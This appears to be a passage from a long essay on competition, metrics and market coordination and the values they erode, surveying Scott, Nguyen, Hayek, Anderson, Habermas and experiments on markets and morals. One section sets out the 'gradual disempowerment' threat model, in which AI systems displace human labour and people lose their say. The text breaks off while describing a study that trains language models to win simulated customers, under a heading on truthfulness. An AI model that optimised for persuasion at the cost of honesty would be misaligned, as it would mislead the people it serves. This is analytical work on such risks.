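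Carlsmith argues that restraining agents that refuse to agree means imposing limits on them, perhaps on growth, weapons, reproduction or the kinds of agents that anyone may create. Whoever imposes the limits needs great foresight and enough power to stop a rival before it becomes dangerous. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing that they would overthrow him. People who call for such control usually imagine it being used wisely, but they might get a tyranny, or a world in which nobody may try anything new. For a pluralist this is an especially bad result, because uniformity can destroy as many values as competition does.

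Central control would also remove some of the good that competition does. Cooperative groups tend to outdo uncooperative ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a related safeguard: customs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others. The economist Robin Hanson worries that this safeguard is already weakening. As cultures merge and grow rich and peaceful, a harmful norm can spread for generations without any rival culture to expose it. Under a single world authority, there might be no rival culture at all.

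However, competition between groups rewards cooperation inside a group, and that cooperation may be used to harm outsiders, as when an army works together to conquer them.

The dilemma is less severe when a narrow rule is enough. A requirement to run a filter leaves each owner free to decide everything else about the farm, and a town council can enforce it. Carlsmith's locusts are a harder case because a rule against creating them would have to work everywhere and perhaps forever. Despite the risks, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on that kind of competition.

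### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues offer a further reason why people have done fairly well under competition so far. Institutions serve people partly because voters and consumers deliberately put pressure on them, but also because institutions depend on people. Someone can buy a coffee because firms need workers and pay them wages. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumers now account for about 70 per cent of spending. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. States have also needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

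Human welfare has survived competition partly because it helps firms and states succeed, just as kindness can survive in a clinic that counts only accurate diagnoses if it helps doctors make them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that welfare would lose this support if AI systems came to do most work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that did not, and a state that insisted on human officials and soldiers would fall behind its rivals. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, even if each did exactly what its owner asked.

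People might still grow richer in this process while losing their say over what the economy produces. In a worse version, firms run by AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits and paid everyone an income, the problem would only move from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They point to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Using the state to protect culture has the same drawback, since it gives the government more control over what people read and believe.

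Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway is rich in oil and still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Institutions also look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and severely disabled people. Laws and loyalties can outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, so their treatment does not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

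*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume unhindered technological progress, which is unlikely because the wider society can hold technology back. This is a good objection to a confident timetable, but a weaker one to the argument about dependence, which requires only that machines eventually replace most human work, even if there are delays. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the firms that profit from automation to spend money on weakening society's resistance.

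### Rivalry that is fair and efficient

People may also lose something through competition that harms nobody's prospects on average. Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, imagines two junior physicists who each have a 50 per cent chance of a permanent post. At first, each gets a post if her own work is good enough. The department then merges the two posts, so that only the physicist with the more important contribution can stay. Each still has a 50 per cent chance, the criteria are as relevant as before, and the department still makes one permanent appointment on average.

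Under the new rules, though, every paper one of them publishes pushes the other closer to failure. Each has a powerful reason to ignore what her success does to her colleague. Hussain thinks the department mistreats them both by adopting rules that give them this reason, even if they are such good friends that they never turn against each other.

The new rules also guarantee that one wins and one loses, so a critic might say that the problem is inequality. Hussain answers with two other schemes. In the first, each physicist again has a separate 50 per cent chance of a post. In the second, a physicist who beats her colleague at both research and teaching gets a post and her colleague does not. If each is better at one, the dean gives posts either to both or to neither, with equal probability. Under both schemes, the two have a 50 per cent chance of the same outcome, but only the second sets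 them against each other.

Scarcity alone does not explain the rivalry either. If two patients need the same kidney, a hospital could hold a lottery or make them play tennis for it. One patient goes without in both cases, but only the tennis match gives them a reason to try to defeat each other.

Hussain accepts competition in ordinary tennis, but he objects to competition when people cannot easily leave it, when it decides who gets important goods, and when the competitors' relationship requires them to care about one another's success in getting those goods. He believes that colleagues have such a relationship, as do fellow citizens, at least with respect to basic goods such as liberty, opportunity and income. A labour market in which losing a job means losing health care therefore damages the community between citizens.

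The claim about citizens is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, because someone who thinks citizens owe one another only fair treatment will see nothing wrong with a fair contest. The claim about colleagues is more convincing, and it is enough to show that there is a value a better measure would not protect. If the department added helpfulness to its criteria, the two physicists would compete at being helpful.

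Hussain argues that giving up extra output for the sake of better relations need not be irrational, since excluding women from senior posts would be wrong even if it made everyone richer. This example shows that output isn't all that matters, but exclusion is a much graver wrong than rivalry, and a large enough gain in output might justify some rivalry. Hussain also doubts that limiting competition would sacrifice much output, because competition wastes money on uninformative advertising and unnecessary credentials, and several European countries limit it without becoming poor or backward.

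His remedies do not require abolishing markets. A society can distribute some goods without a contest, for example by giving a college place to every student who reaches a set standard. California's 1960 plan for higher education combined competition with open access. School leavers competed for places at the University of California, which were open to the top 12.5 per cent, and at the state universities, which were open to the top third, but any adult able to benefit could attend a community college. A society can also lower the stakes of a contest by guaranteeing everyone a minimum and capping what winners can buy. People would still compete for bigger houses and shorter waits for medical tests, but they could see a doctor without first having to compete for a job.

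## Coordination by administration, score and price

If colleges admit every student who reaches a set standard, students don't have to compete for places, but somebody has to set the standard, and officials have to apply it to thousands of strangers. The second premise of the argument against efficiency is that coordinating people for efficiency requires a common measure. Officials, publishers of rankings and markets all coordinate strangers, but they measure different things, with different effects on the people subject to those measures.

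### Counting trees

The political scientist James C. Scott began *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the forests of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Villagers used these forests for grazing, firewood, fodder, fruit and medicinal plants. The rulers' officials wanted to know how much revenue the timber would bring in each year.

1. Foresters counted the wood. In one survey, assistants carried nails in different colours for five sizes of tree, hammered one into every tree and worked out the totals from the nails they had left. Tables based on a standard tree converted the totals into a volume of timber.
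2. Mixed woodland was hard to count and awkward to log, so foresters replaced it. They cleared the undergrowth and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine in straight rows, with trees of the same age together.
3. The first planted generation grew well on soil that the old forest had built up, and for about a century the owners made more money.
4. Then growth faltered. As DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, recounts, the clearing had driven out insects, birds and mammals and removed the rotting wood that replenished the soil. Storms flattened stands of identical trees, and pests that fed on one species multiplied. Scott cites an estimate that second-generation stands produced 20 to 30 per cent less.
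5. Foresters tried to put back what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes for the birds, and schoolchildren looked after imported ant colonies.

The officials wanted what Scott calls "legibility", or how easily someone at a distance can see what a place contains. Mapping the old forest made it somewhat more legible, but replanting made it far more so because the new forest looked like the map.

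Villagers lost fodder and medicines as soon as the old woods were cut down, which is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict for things the measure omitted. The timber declined generations later, a failure by the officials' own standard. The pluralist argument depends only on the first loss, because the villagers would have been no better off if the spruce had kept flourishing.

On the whole, planted forests have done better than Scott's account suggests. According to *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, later investigations did not confirm that the declining yields reported in Germany in the 1920s were an extensive problem. European forests now generally grow faster than they did fifty years ago, partly because of extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen. Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*,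 attributes much of the trouble in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites.

Foresters elsewhere have also learned from their mistakes. In South Australia, the second crop of pines grew about 30 per cent less than the first. Researchers blamed weeds and burning, which destroyed organic matter. Once foresters corrected both and planted better stock, later crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, a 62,000-hectare plantation grew a single species of pine for three generations. On the plots researchers measured, which received no fertiliser, the third crop did at least as well as the second.

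Scott's case is stronger for resilience than for yield. *Sap flow and growth response of Norway spruce* reports that spruce covers almost half of Czech forest land, compared with a natural share of 11 per cent, and that people often planted it in places that did not suit it. *The increasing role of drought as an inciting factor* describes a Central European landscape where bark beetles and other causes damaged nearly half of the spruce between 2000 and 2021, mostly after 2017. A computer model reproduced the outbreak only when it included drought, so planting one species was not the whole cause. Still, an inventory of timber volume does not measure how much of that timber a single insect species could destroy.

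### Knowledge that stays where it is

Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for practical knowledge that people gain by doing something in a particular place and can't fully write down. A farmer may know when one corner of a field is dry enough to plough but be unable to give a rule for it. Scott argued that formal plans always depend on knowledge like this, even when planners despise it.

Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government in Tanzania moved about five million farmers and their families into planned villages. Nyerere wanted them to have schools, hospitals and clean water, and villages were also easier to tax. According to Scott's summary, which DeLong quotes, many of the new houses stood by main roads on poor or unfamiliar land, too far from the fields for farmers to watch their crops, and crowding helped cholera spread. Farmers limited the damage by running away, smuggling and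 complying slowly.

Nyerere's aims weren't foreign to the farmers, who presumably wanted clean water too, but his officials didn't know how to farm there. Much of Scott's evidence similarly shows that planners chose bad means. It doesn't show that they served the wrong ends, or only one end, and a monist could accept all of it.

The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, thought Scott was also unfair to standardised knowledge. He described a couple with no wine-making experience who followed the advice of two professors in the Languedoc and produced wine that critics compared to the best Bordeaux. He observed that people expect stories about following expert advice to end badly, until their children fall ill or they have to fly. Infant mortality has fallen dramatically, almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health displaced folk practices,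 which in some places included cutting umbilical cords with rusty sickles. On the eve of the Second World War, infant mortality in Italy was as high as it was in Uganda when Seabright wrote his review.

Seabright also complained that Scott used "fail" in two senses. A scheme can fail by delivering less than its supporters hoped, or by leaving people worse off than if nobody had tried it. Soviet collectivisation failed in the second sense, but scientific agriculture clearly did not, and Scott never quite decided whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. The first sense is close to the weaker reading of the premise that gains do not make up for losses, and the second is close to the stronger reading. Scott's cases broadly support the weaker reading, but they support the stronger one mainly where a powerful state could ignore the people it was reorganising.

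Scott later accepted part of this. In a 2010 reply to critics in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he wrote that local practices can be oppressive and that legibility is morally neutral. France's revolutionaries replaced the medieval estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights, which Scott called a great emancipation. The same change also allowed the state to conscript soldiers for Napoleon's wars.

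### A shared standard is not a shared scale

Metres, surnames and land registers help strangers deal with one another without ranking anyone's ends. The internet is even more standardised, and it too can serve organisations with different ends, such as a monastery and a casino. As Cato Unbound's *Coordination vs. Coercion* (2010) points out, nearly every connected computer has a unique numerical address, and millions of private organisations adopted this system because they wanted access to what others had put online.

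Officials need a scale of value only when they have to trade one end against another on other people's behalf. The German foresters needed to count their timber to know how much they had, but counting it did not commit them to maximising revenue. They could still have kept some woods for grazing.

A standard that ranks nothing can still change people. Scott's example is Batavia, on Java, where the Dutch believed there was a distinct group of "Chinese". These people did not describe themselves that way, and their customs blended into those of their neighbours. The Dutch gave them a separate zone, courts, schools and headmen. After about sixty years, people had taken on the identity that officials had largely invented.

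### Becoming attached to a number

The Dutch needed courts and police to change how people saw themselves, but a fitness tracker can have the same effect on someone who bought it voluntarily. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls a relative who went on holiday in Europe with two friends. She had hoped for museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not yet walked far enough. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

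He calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. In their surroundings they encounter a simplified version of those values, often a number. They adopt it unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

This differs from the gaming usually meant by Goodhart's law. The rat breeders of Hanoi exploited a bounty on tails, but they only ever wanted the money. The rankings of American law schools by *US News & World Report* show both effects. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before the rankings, some schools concentrated on academic research, others on corporate practice and others on serving poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, a school that kept an unusual mission fell in them, and then lost donations and applicants. Its dean might give in without changing their mind about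 what a law school is for, which Nguyen classes as a response to bad incentives.

The rankings seem to have changed many applicants more deeply. Before the rankings, choosing between law schools with different missions had pushed applicants to consider what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. In online discussions after the rankings began, most appeared to assume that they should aim for the highest-ranked school they could get into.

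People can use a number without their values being captured by it when they still judge it by something else they care about. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after months at a laptop may aim for a daily step count, then drop the target if they don't feel better after a while. An aspiring immigration lawyer may check law school rankings because a well-known school brings influence, but still choose a lower-ranked one that teaches activism.

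Capture can also occur without changing a person's stated values. An academic may sincerely say that she seeks truth and understanding, yet judge each article by its citations. Nguyen calls this "application capture" because it occurs when she applies her values to a particular decision. Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook, where the mission was to bring people together but the company in practice counted users. An extract in *Time* from *System Error*, by Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein, quotes a 2016 memo in which the executive Andrew Bosworth treated anything that connected more people more often as "*de facto* good".

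It is hard to tell whether someone has been captured by a metric or is just responding to rewards. Employers care about law school rankings, so an applicant who follows them may be sensible. Nguyen's better evidence is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators warned loudly that the ranking was a gross simplification, but the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments came to care intensely about their position. No concrete reward depended on it, though prestige may have been enough to motivate them. A cleaner test would be to remove every reward and see what people do. For example, a walker who stays at home because their Fitbit's battery is flat has probably been captured.

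Nguyen accepts that most values come from others, such as parents, friends or a religion, and that people usually adjust them to fit their own lives. But an institution's metric has to stay the same across departments and be easy to record, so it leaves out much that is subtle. In an abstract for a talk at Ohio State University, he added that large institutions usually design metrics for their own purposes, such as bureaucratic management. Someone who adopts such a metric as a personal goal lets the institution's purposes determine what counts as a good run or a good education.

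Capture also undermines Neth's remedy for bad proxies, which was to stop optimising when true value starts to fall. Managers who have come to care about the score itself will see the score rising and miss the fall in true value.

Value capture can help people, though. They buy step counters because counting their steps motivates them to exercise, and Nguyen accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh the harms. Rankings can also be fairer than the methods they replace. Applicants used to learn about law schools by visiting them and talking to people, which must have been easier for those with money and lawyers in the family.

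Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, compares institutional metrics with the scores in games. A player can care intensely about winning for an evening and then put the game away, but it is much harder to stop caring about a citation count. In an interview about the book, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he summarised value capture as "the simplified version takes over". The definition has barely changed since his 2024 paper, but the comparison with games suggests a practical test of whether a person can still stop playing. The earlier paper also recommends keeping values at different scales. For instance, a hospital may need one definition of a successful operation, while a family can have its own idea of a good Sunday.

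### What the buyer of tin needs to know

Rankings coordinate people partly by giving them the same goal, whereas Hayek thought prices could coordinate people whose goals stayed different. His example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is tin becoming scarcer, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why. Some switch to substitutes, and then the makers of the substitutes have to adjust as well.

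Suppose one buyer uses tin to make food cans and another uses it to make organ pipes. When the price of tin rises, the canner may use thinner plate and the organ builder may choose a different alloy. They can adjust without anyone having to compare the value of canned food with the value of organ music, whereas a planner who allocated tin by command would have to make a judgment much like that.

The planner would also lack the necessary knowledge. Hayek pointed to shippers who make a living by filling half-empty steamers and to estate agents who know which house has just become available. Statistics lump such things together and lose the details that matter. DeLong thinks Scott's defence of *mētis* is essentially Hayek's argument, and that Scott avoided saying so because he did not want to be taken for a free-market libertarian. But Hayek's version goes further in a way that matters to pluralists,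 because on his account the planner is ignorant of people's priorities as well as their fields and machines. He described the economic problem as using resources for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, written in the 1970s, Hayek argued that a market order connects people through their means, so people with different ends can benefit from one another's efforts without agreeing on what the efforts are for. When a devout farmer sells wheat to an atheist publisher and buys the publisher's books, each supports a way of life they think is mistaken.

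Mises was therefore right that choosing among many methods of production requires a common denominator, but the denominator need not measure how much the ends are worth. Hayek described prices as numbers that reflect no property of the thing itself. The price of tin reflects how scarce it is relative to what people will give up for it. This is the best reply to the second premise, because people can use prices as a common measure while disagreeing about what matters to them.

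### Whose ends the price counts

Prices rank ends in one sense, since they determine which of two buyers gets the last item. Suppose a shop has one electric heater left. A pensioner on £200 a week would pay £40 for it, a fifth of her income, because her flat is freezing. A banker on £4,000 a week would pay £80, or 2 per cent of his income, to warm the terrace during a party. At any price between £40 and £80, the banker gets the heater. This outcome passes a Kaldor-Hicks test because he would pay more for it.

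Defenders of markets can reply that the problem is the distribution of income, and that a government can give the pensioner more money without changing the price of heaters. This answers most of the objection, but it works less well when needs differ, because someone with a serious disability may need far more than an equal income to live as others do.

It also assumes that the rich will let a government redistribute. In a reply in Cato Unbound, Scott compared large firms to the early Malay chiefs who seized a narrow point on a river and charged passing traders a toll. The chiefs learned to keep the toll low enough that trade continued. Firms, he argued, likewise try to turn uncertain profits into guaranteed ones, and in a democracy they can do so by paying for lobbying and legal expertise. He thought the Hayekian case was strong for markets of small traders. As an example of exchange under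 large inequality, he described a poor person in India who sells a kidney to buy food, a choice that is voluntary only in the strictest sense.

Scott suggested that people might aim for "institutions that were more like languages and less like markets". Academies try to control a language and mostly fail, while any speaker can coin a word that others adopt if they find it useful. Speakers don't need money to take part. But the comparison helps little with heaters, because two people can use the same word at once but not the same heater.

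Scott had also argued that markets standardise as much as states do, a claim DeLong called undemonstrated at best. DeLong argued that shoppers buy tasteless tomatoes bred for machine picking because they are cheap, and that nobody misses the skill of washing clothes on a river stone. He also saw practical skill throughout large companies, including the flick of the wrist that gets a barcode past a scanner. Seabright, another critic, added that trade makes shops in different countries more alike but gives most customers far more choice, and that anyone who had lived under central planning would know the choice mattered more. Trade does widen the choice of apples, but it is less clear that it also widens the choice of ways of living, since an occupation that nobody will pay for can disappear from a town whose shops are full.

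### Goods that a price can damage

Elizabeth Anderson's objection would apply even if everyone had the same income. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argued that people value different goods in different ways and that markets embody only one of these ways. Treating something as a commodity means valuing it for use. Buyers and sellers deal impersonally, each looks after their own interests, and anyone dissatisfied goes elsewhere. The market responds to what people want and can pay for, whether or not they have good reasons for wanting it.

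These rules suit the sale of a bag of screws, but Anderson thinks they damage goods that people can realise only by valuing them differently. Friends do favours for each other and expect some return over the years, but a friend who sent an invoice for helping with a house move would have misunderstood the relationship. Other goods depend on people sharing them. If every street and park had a private owner who could charge for entry, people might still be able to walk where they liked, but they would no longer meet there as equal members of the public.

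Anderson's most contested example is commercial surrogacy. She argues that a contract requiring a woman to carry a child and give it up also requires her to suppress any love she comes to feel for the child, as if it were a fault in her work. Anderson thinks this treats the pregnancy as something for others to use. Critics reply that some surrogates feel no such attachment and are proud of what they do, and that banning their work does not show them more respect.

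The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski give a broader reply in *Markets without Limits* (2016), arguing that the meaning of a payment is largely a matter of convention. If cash seems insulting in one culture and considerate in another, people could change the convention instead of restricting the sale. This reply is effective against arguments about the symbolic meaning of money, such as Raz's about companionship. It is less effective against Anderson's claim about the rules that buyers and sellers follow, because a friend who will leave as soon as somebody offers better terms is a worse friend under any convention.

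Payment alone does not impose those rules. Doctors earn salaries, but the sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that medicine depends on professional ethics because patients cannot easily judge their treatment. In *Rival views of economic competition*, Ergen and Kohl (2020) cite his warning against open competition in the professions. They also recount Karl Polanyi's praise for the mills at New Lanark in Scotland, where Robert Owen provided education, music and shorter hours. Polanyi attributed the mills' high profits to good organisation and rested workers. Wages were only one reason the workers were so loyal to Owen.

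Anderson's argument is therefore stronger when it concerns the norms that govern an activity than when critics use it against all payment. More money would answer the objection about purchasing power, since the pensioner could then buy her heater, but it would not answer Anderson's, because no amount of money would turn a hired companion into a friend. Experiments with fines and markets address the empirical question of how often payment drives out other motives.

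### Money, power and conversation

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a general account of when such damage occurs. He distinguished two ways of coordinating people, the first of which is reaching an understanding. One person makes a claim, and the other may accept it or ask for reasons. A man might tell his brother, for example, that it is unfair for one of them to do all the caring for their mother. They act together because both accept the outcome.

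The other way to coordinate people works through the consequences of their actions. An employer offers a wage or an official threatens a fine, and people adjust without having to be persuaded of anything. Habermas called money and administrative power "steering media" and did not want to abolish them. They spare people a great deal of discussion, and a society of millions could not discuss every delivery of goods.

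Habermas called the economy and the state administration, which run on money and power, the "system". The "lifeworld" is the background of shared meanings, relationships and skills that people draw on when they talk to each other. People have to renew it constantly by passing on and revising a culture, maintaining ties of solidarity and bringing up children who can take responsibility for what they do. Habermas thought they could do this only through communication. Paying people to attend a funeral, for example, won't make them mourn.

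On this theory, harm arises when money and power replace communication in these tasks. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. The typical results are a loss of meaning, weaker solidarity and psychological distress. One of his examples was the welfare state, which he supported. A person who needs help in old age has to describe a complicated situation as a legal entitlement, and the welfare office often responds with money even when part of the problem is loneliness.

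Habermas's account explains why the same payment can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. It also applies to scores such as step counts, which Habermas did not write about. A ranking replaces something important when it takes the place of students' conversations about what they want from their education, but not when it helps a university allocate rooms.

In *What's Critical about Critical Theory?* (1985), Nancy Fraser objected to Habermas's placing the family in the lifeworld and paid work in the system. Bringing up children involves feeding and washing them as well as teaching them to speak, so it is work too, and women have done most of it without pay. Families also contain money and power. A wife who depends on her husband's income may agree with him because she can't afford not to. A state benefit paid to her brings money and administration into the home, but it may also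 let her speak freely there for the first time.

Habermas can partly answer this objection. He distinguished agreements that people reach by giving reasons from those that rest on unexamined custom, so he can criticise a family that relies on such custom. But he would then concede Fraser's main point, that the boundary between system and lifeworld is a poor guide to where money and power do harm. DeLong's examples of practical skill suggest that offices involve conversation too. It seems better to ask of each activity whether its success depends on people understanding and accepting one another's reasons, and whether a payment or a rule makes that harder or easier. Habermas's theory remains defensible in this form, but it no longer provides a general reason to keep money out of the home.

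### What people have to agree on

Coordination by price requires the least agreement about ends. The canner and the organ builder need only respect each other's property, keep their contracts and accept some rule about what may be sold. Prices cannot supply that rule, since a price for votes or kidneys exists only after people have allowed the sale. Michael Walzer's theory of justice concerns this kind of boundary. People also have to settle the distribution of income separately, because it determines how much each person's ends count.

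Administration can work without agreement among the people it governs, at least for a time. Prussian villagers, for example, did not have to share their rulers' interest in revenue. But to maximise anything, officials need a single end or a rate for trading several ends against each other. They can avoid choosing either by setting only shared standards and minimum requirements, as a government does when it registers land without directing how owners use it.

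Scores are unusual because they can produce agreement that wasn't there before. Law schools and their applicants had different aims when the rankings started, and nobody asked them to agree. Their aims converged later, as schools followed the incentives and applicants adopted rank as a goal. An official who studies such a field afterwards may conclude that everyone had always wanted the same thing and that the score merely recorded it.

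Only conversation, in Habermas's sense, requires people to accept common reasons, and only on the matter at hand. Two brothers can agree on who looks after their mother without sharing a view of the good life. Large numbers of strangers can't do this for every decision, so they need prices, administrative offices and sometimes scores. They still have to talk about some decisions. A town may run a market in its square with standard weights and posted prices, but its people have to discuss whether to sell the square. The second premise is therefore true of anyone who has to maximise one total on behalf of people with different ends, but not of coordination in general.

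## Which values suffer: the evidence

Anderson and Habermas expected prices and official procedures to damage some goods and leave others unharmed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that anything a score omits will shrink if it competes with what the score measures. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions in day-care centres, laboratory markets, computer simulations and social media feeds. Some of the best-known results look weaker after later tests, and in a few cases a market or a target seems to have strengthened something people care about.

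### Obligation

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with their children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late, a small sum compared with the monthly fee of about $380. At the start of week 17, those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

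| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations. Parents may have worried that coming late too often would have serious consequences, such as their child's expulsion, because the contract didn't mention lateness. They then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment, and they still knew this when the fine ended. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't exploit. The fine turned it into a service they could buy, and they kept treating it as one when the price fell to zero.

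Only the second explanation involves the loss of a value. On the first, parents had been punctual out of caution, whether or not they also felt obliged. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that their data cannot distinguish between the two. The second explanation also needs an extra assumption, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for the last four weeks. They cite some support from another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 IQ test questions. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those who were offered no payment for their answers.

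The result probably depends on the fine being small. Many American day-care centres charge a large fee that increases with the delay, and Gneezy and Rustichini's casual impression was that few parents there are late.

Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, turned the study into a survey and got the opposite result. They described the situation to people recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often under a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers once it ended. There was very little sign that the fine had weakened their social motives. People may be poor at predicting their own lateness, so a survey cannot overturn a field study. But the original finding rests on six centres in one part of one city, which is weak support for a general claim about fines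 and obligation.

Larger studies have tested whether payment weakens the sense of duty behind vaccination. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* examined modest payments for Covid-19 vaccination and ruled out even small declines in later vaccination, in morals and civic responsibility, and in trust in the people providing the vaccines.

*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with all 41,548 adults in a mid-sized German city. The payments had no direct effect on whether people got vaccinated, but people who lived with a recipient were less likely to get a booster. They may have lost their sense of duty or resented being left out.

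### Concern for third parties

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered 124 people in Bonn €10 each to let the experimenters kill a healthy young mouse. If a participant declined, the mouse would live for about two more years. Of the participants, 45.9 per cent took the money.

Other participants made the decision in a market. Over ten rounds, a seller who was responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed on a price, they received the money and the mouse died. In these paired markets, 72.2 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. In larger markets with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 75.9 per cent, and average prices fell from €6.40 in the first round to €4.50 in the last. People who decided alone had to be offered €47.50 before the same share agreed to let the mouse die as in the paired market. When Falk and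 Szech replaced the mouse with a shop coupon, the market made little difference, which suggested that markets weaken moral values in particular.

Falk and Szech tested whether bargaining makes people more willing to accept money for letting a mouse be killed. Every condition offered money, so they did not test whether pricing a life changes how people see it. The mice came from laboratories that would otherwise have killed them, so the experiment saved many lives, though participants learned this only afterwards.

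The comparison was flawed because people who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds in which to give in. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of repeated choice. Their participants in Zurich could take money for themselves or let the experimenters donate 60 Swiss francs, enough for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

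| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no significant difference. The ten-round figures are based on the lowest sum each person accepted in any round, which partly explains why they are higher. If each person's median is used instead, the figure is about 57 per cent both with and without a market, still well above the one-round figures. Many participants kept to a high standard in some rounds and a low one in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may have made people feel entitled to behave worse in another.

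Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, then found conditions in which a market did make a large difference. Each trade in their experiment cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. People who decided alone repeated their choices as often as the traders did, which avoided the earlier flaw. When each trader could exchange only one unit, the market eroded moral behaviour somewhat. When any trader could supply the whole market, trade rose to the level expected of people who don't care about vaccines. In that market, 83 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did relatively large harm, compared with 16 per cent in the single-unit market.

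Traders seem to have made the trade mainly because they thought someone else would make it anyway. Those whom the researchers led to expect more activity from others traded more themselves. One of Alexander's fish farmers who keeps a filter running at least makes the lake a little cleaner, but a trader who held back in this market could expect to save no vaccines.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants how socially appropriate such trades were. Participants judged the trades slightly less harshly in markets than in individual decisions, but about equally harshly in every kind of market, including the one where moral behaviour collapsed. Most still thought the trades were wrong and made them anyway. Critics who say that markets erode values may mean that people stop believing in those values or that people stop acting on them. This experiment is mainly evidence that people stop acting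 on them, which still harms those who need vaccines.

These experiments differ in their details, which seem to matter a great deal. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at moving sliders and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

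On average, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If such behaviour follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the group that did not compete. Four of the designs showed a statistically significant negative effect, one showed a positive effect, and most showed no clear effect. The teams had rated one another's designs beforehand, and the better-rated half gave no good evidence of harm. Huber and colleagues calculate that a single design picked at random could easily have produced any result from a drop of 0.48 standard deviations to a rise of 0.31.

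Participants competed with strangers online, so we can learn little from the results about colleagues like Hussain's two physicists. But the results show that one striking experiment, whether with mice or vaccines, is weak evidence about competition in general.

Other evidence suggests that markets can build concern for others. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, studied a part of Ethiopia where markets had grown out of military camps. The army had chosen the sites for defence rather than trade, so Rustagi could compare members of the same clan who happened to live nearer to a market or further away. According to *New research*, the University of Warwick's summary of the study, people further from a market reciprocated less in an experimental game, spent less time monitoring their shared forest and were less likely to have made rules about grazing. An extra hour's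 distance lowered each of these by more than 20 percentage points. People near a market may have had other advantages, such as better roads. Still, the contrast with the laboratory markets could arise because villagers who trade in the same place for years have a reason to be trustworthy, while participants in Bonn were bargaining over a harm that the experimenters had built into every sale.

### Truthfulness

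In *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win customers, votes or attention.

1. The model read a real product description and wrote competing sales pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by another language model, chose the pitch they preferred.
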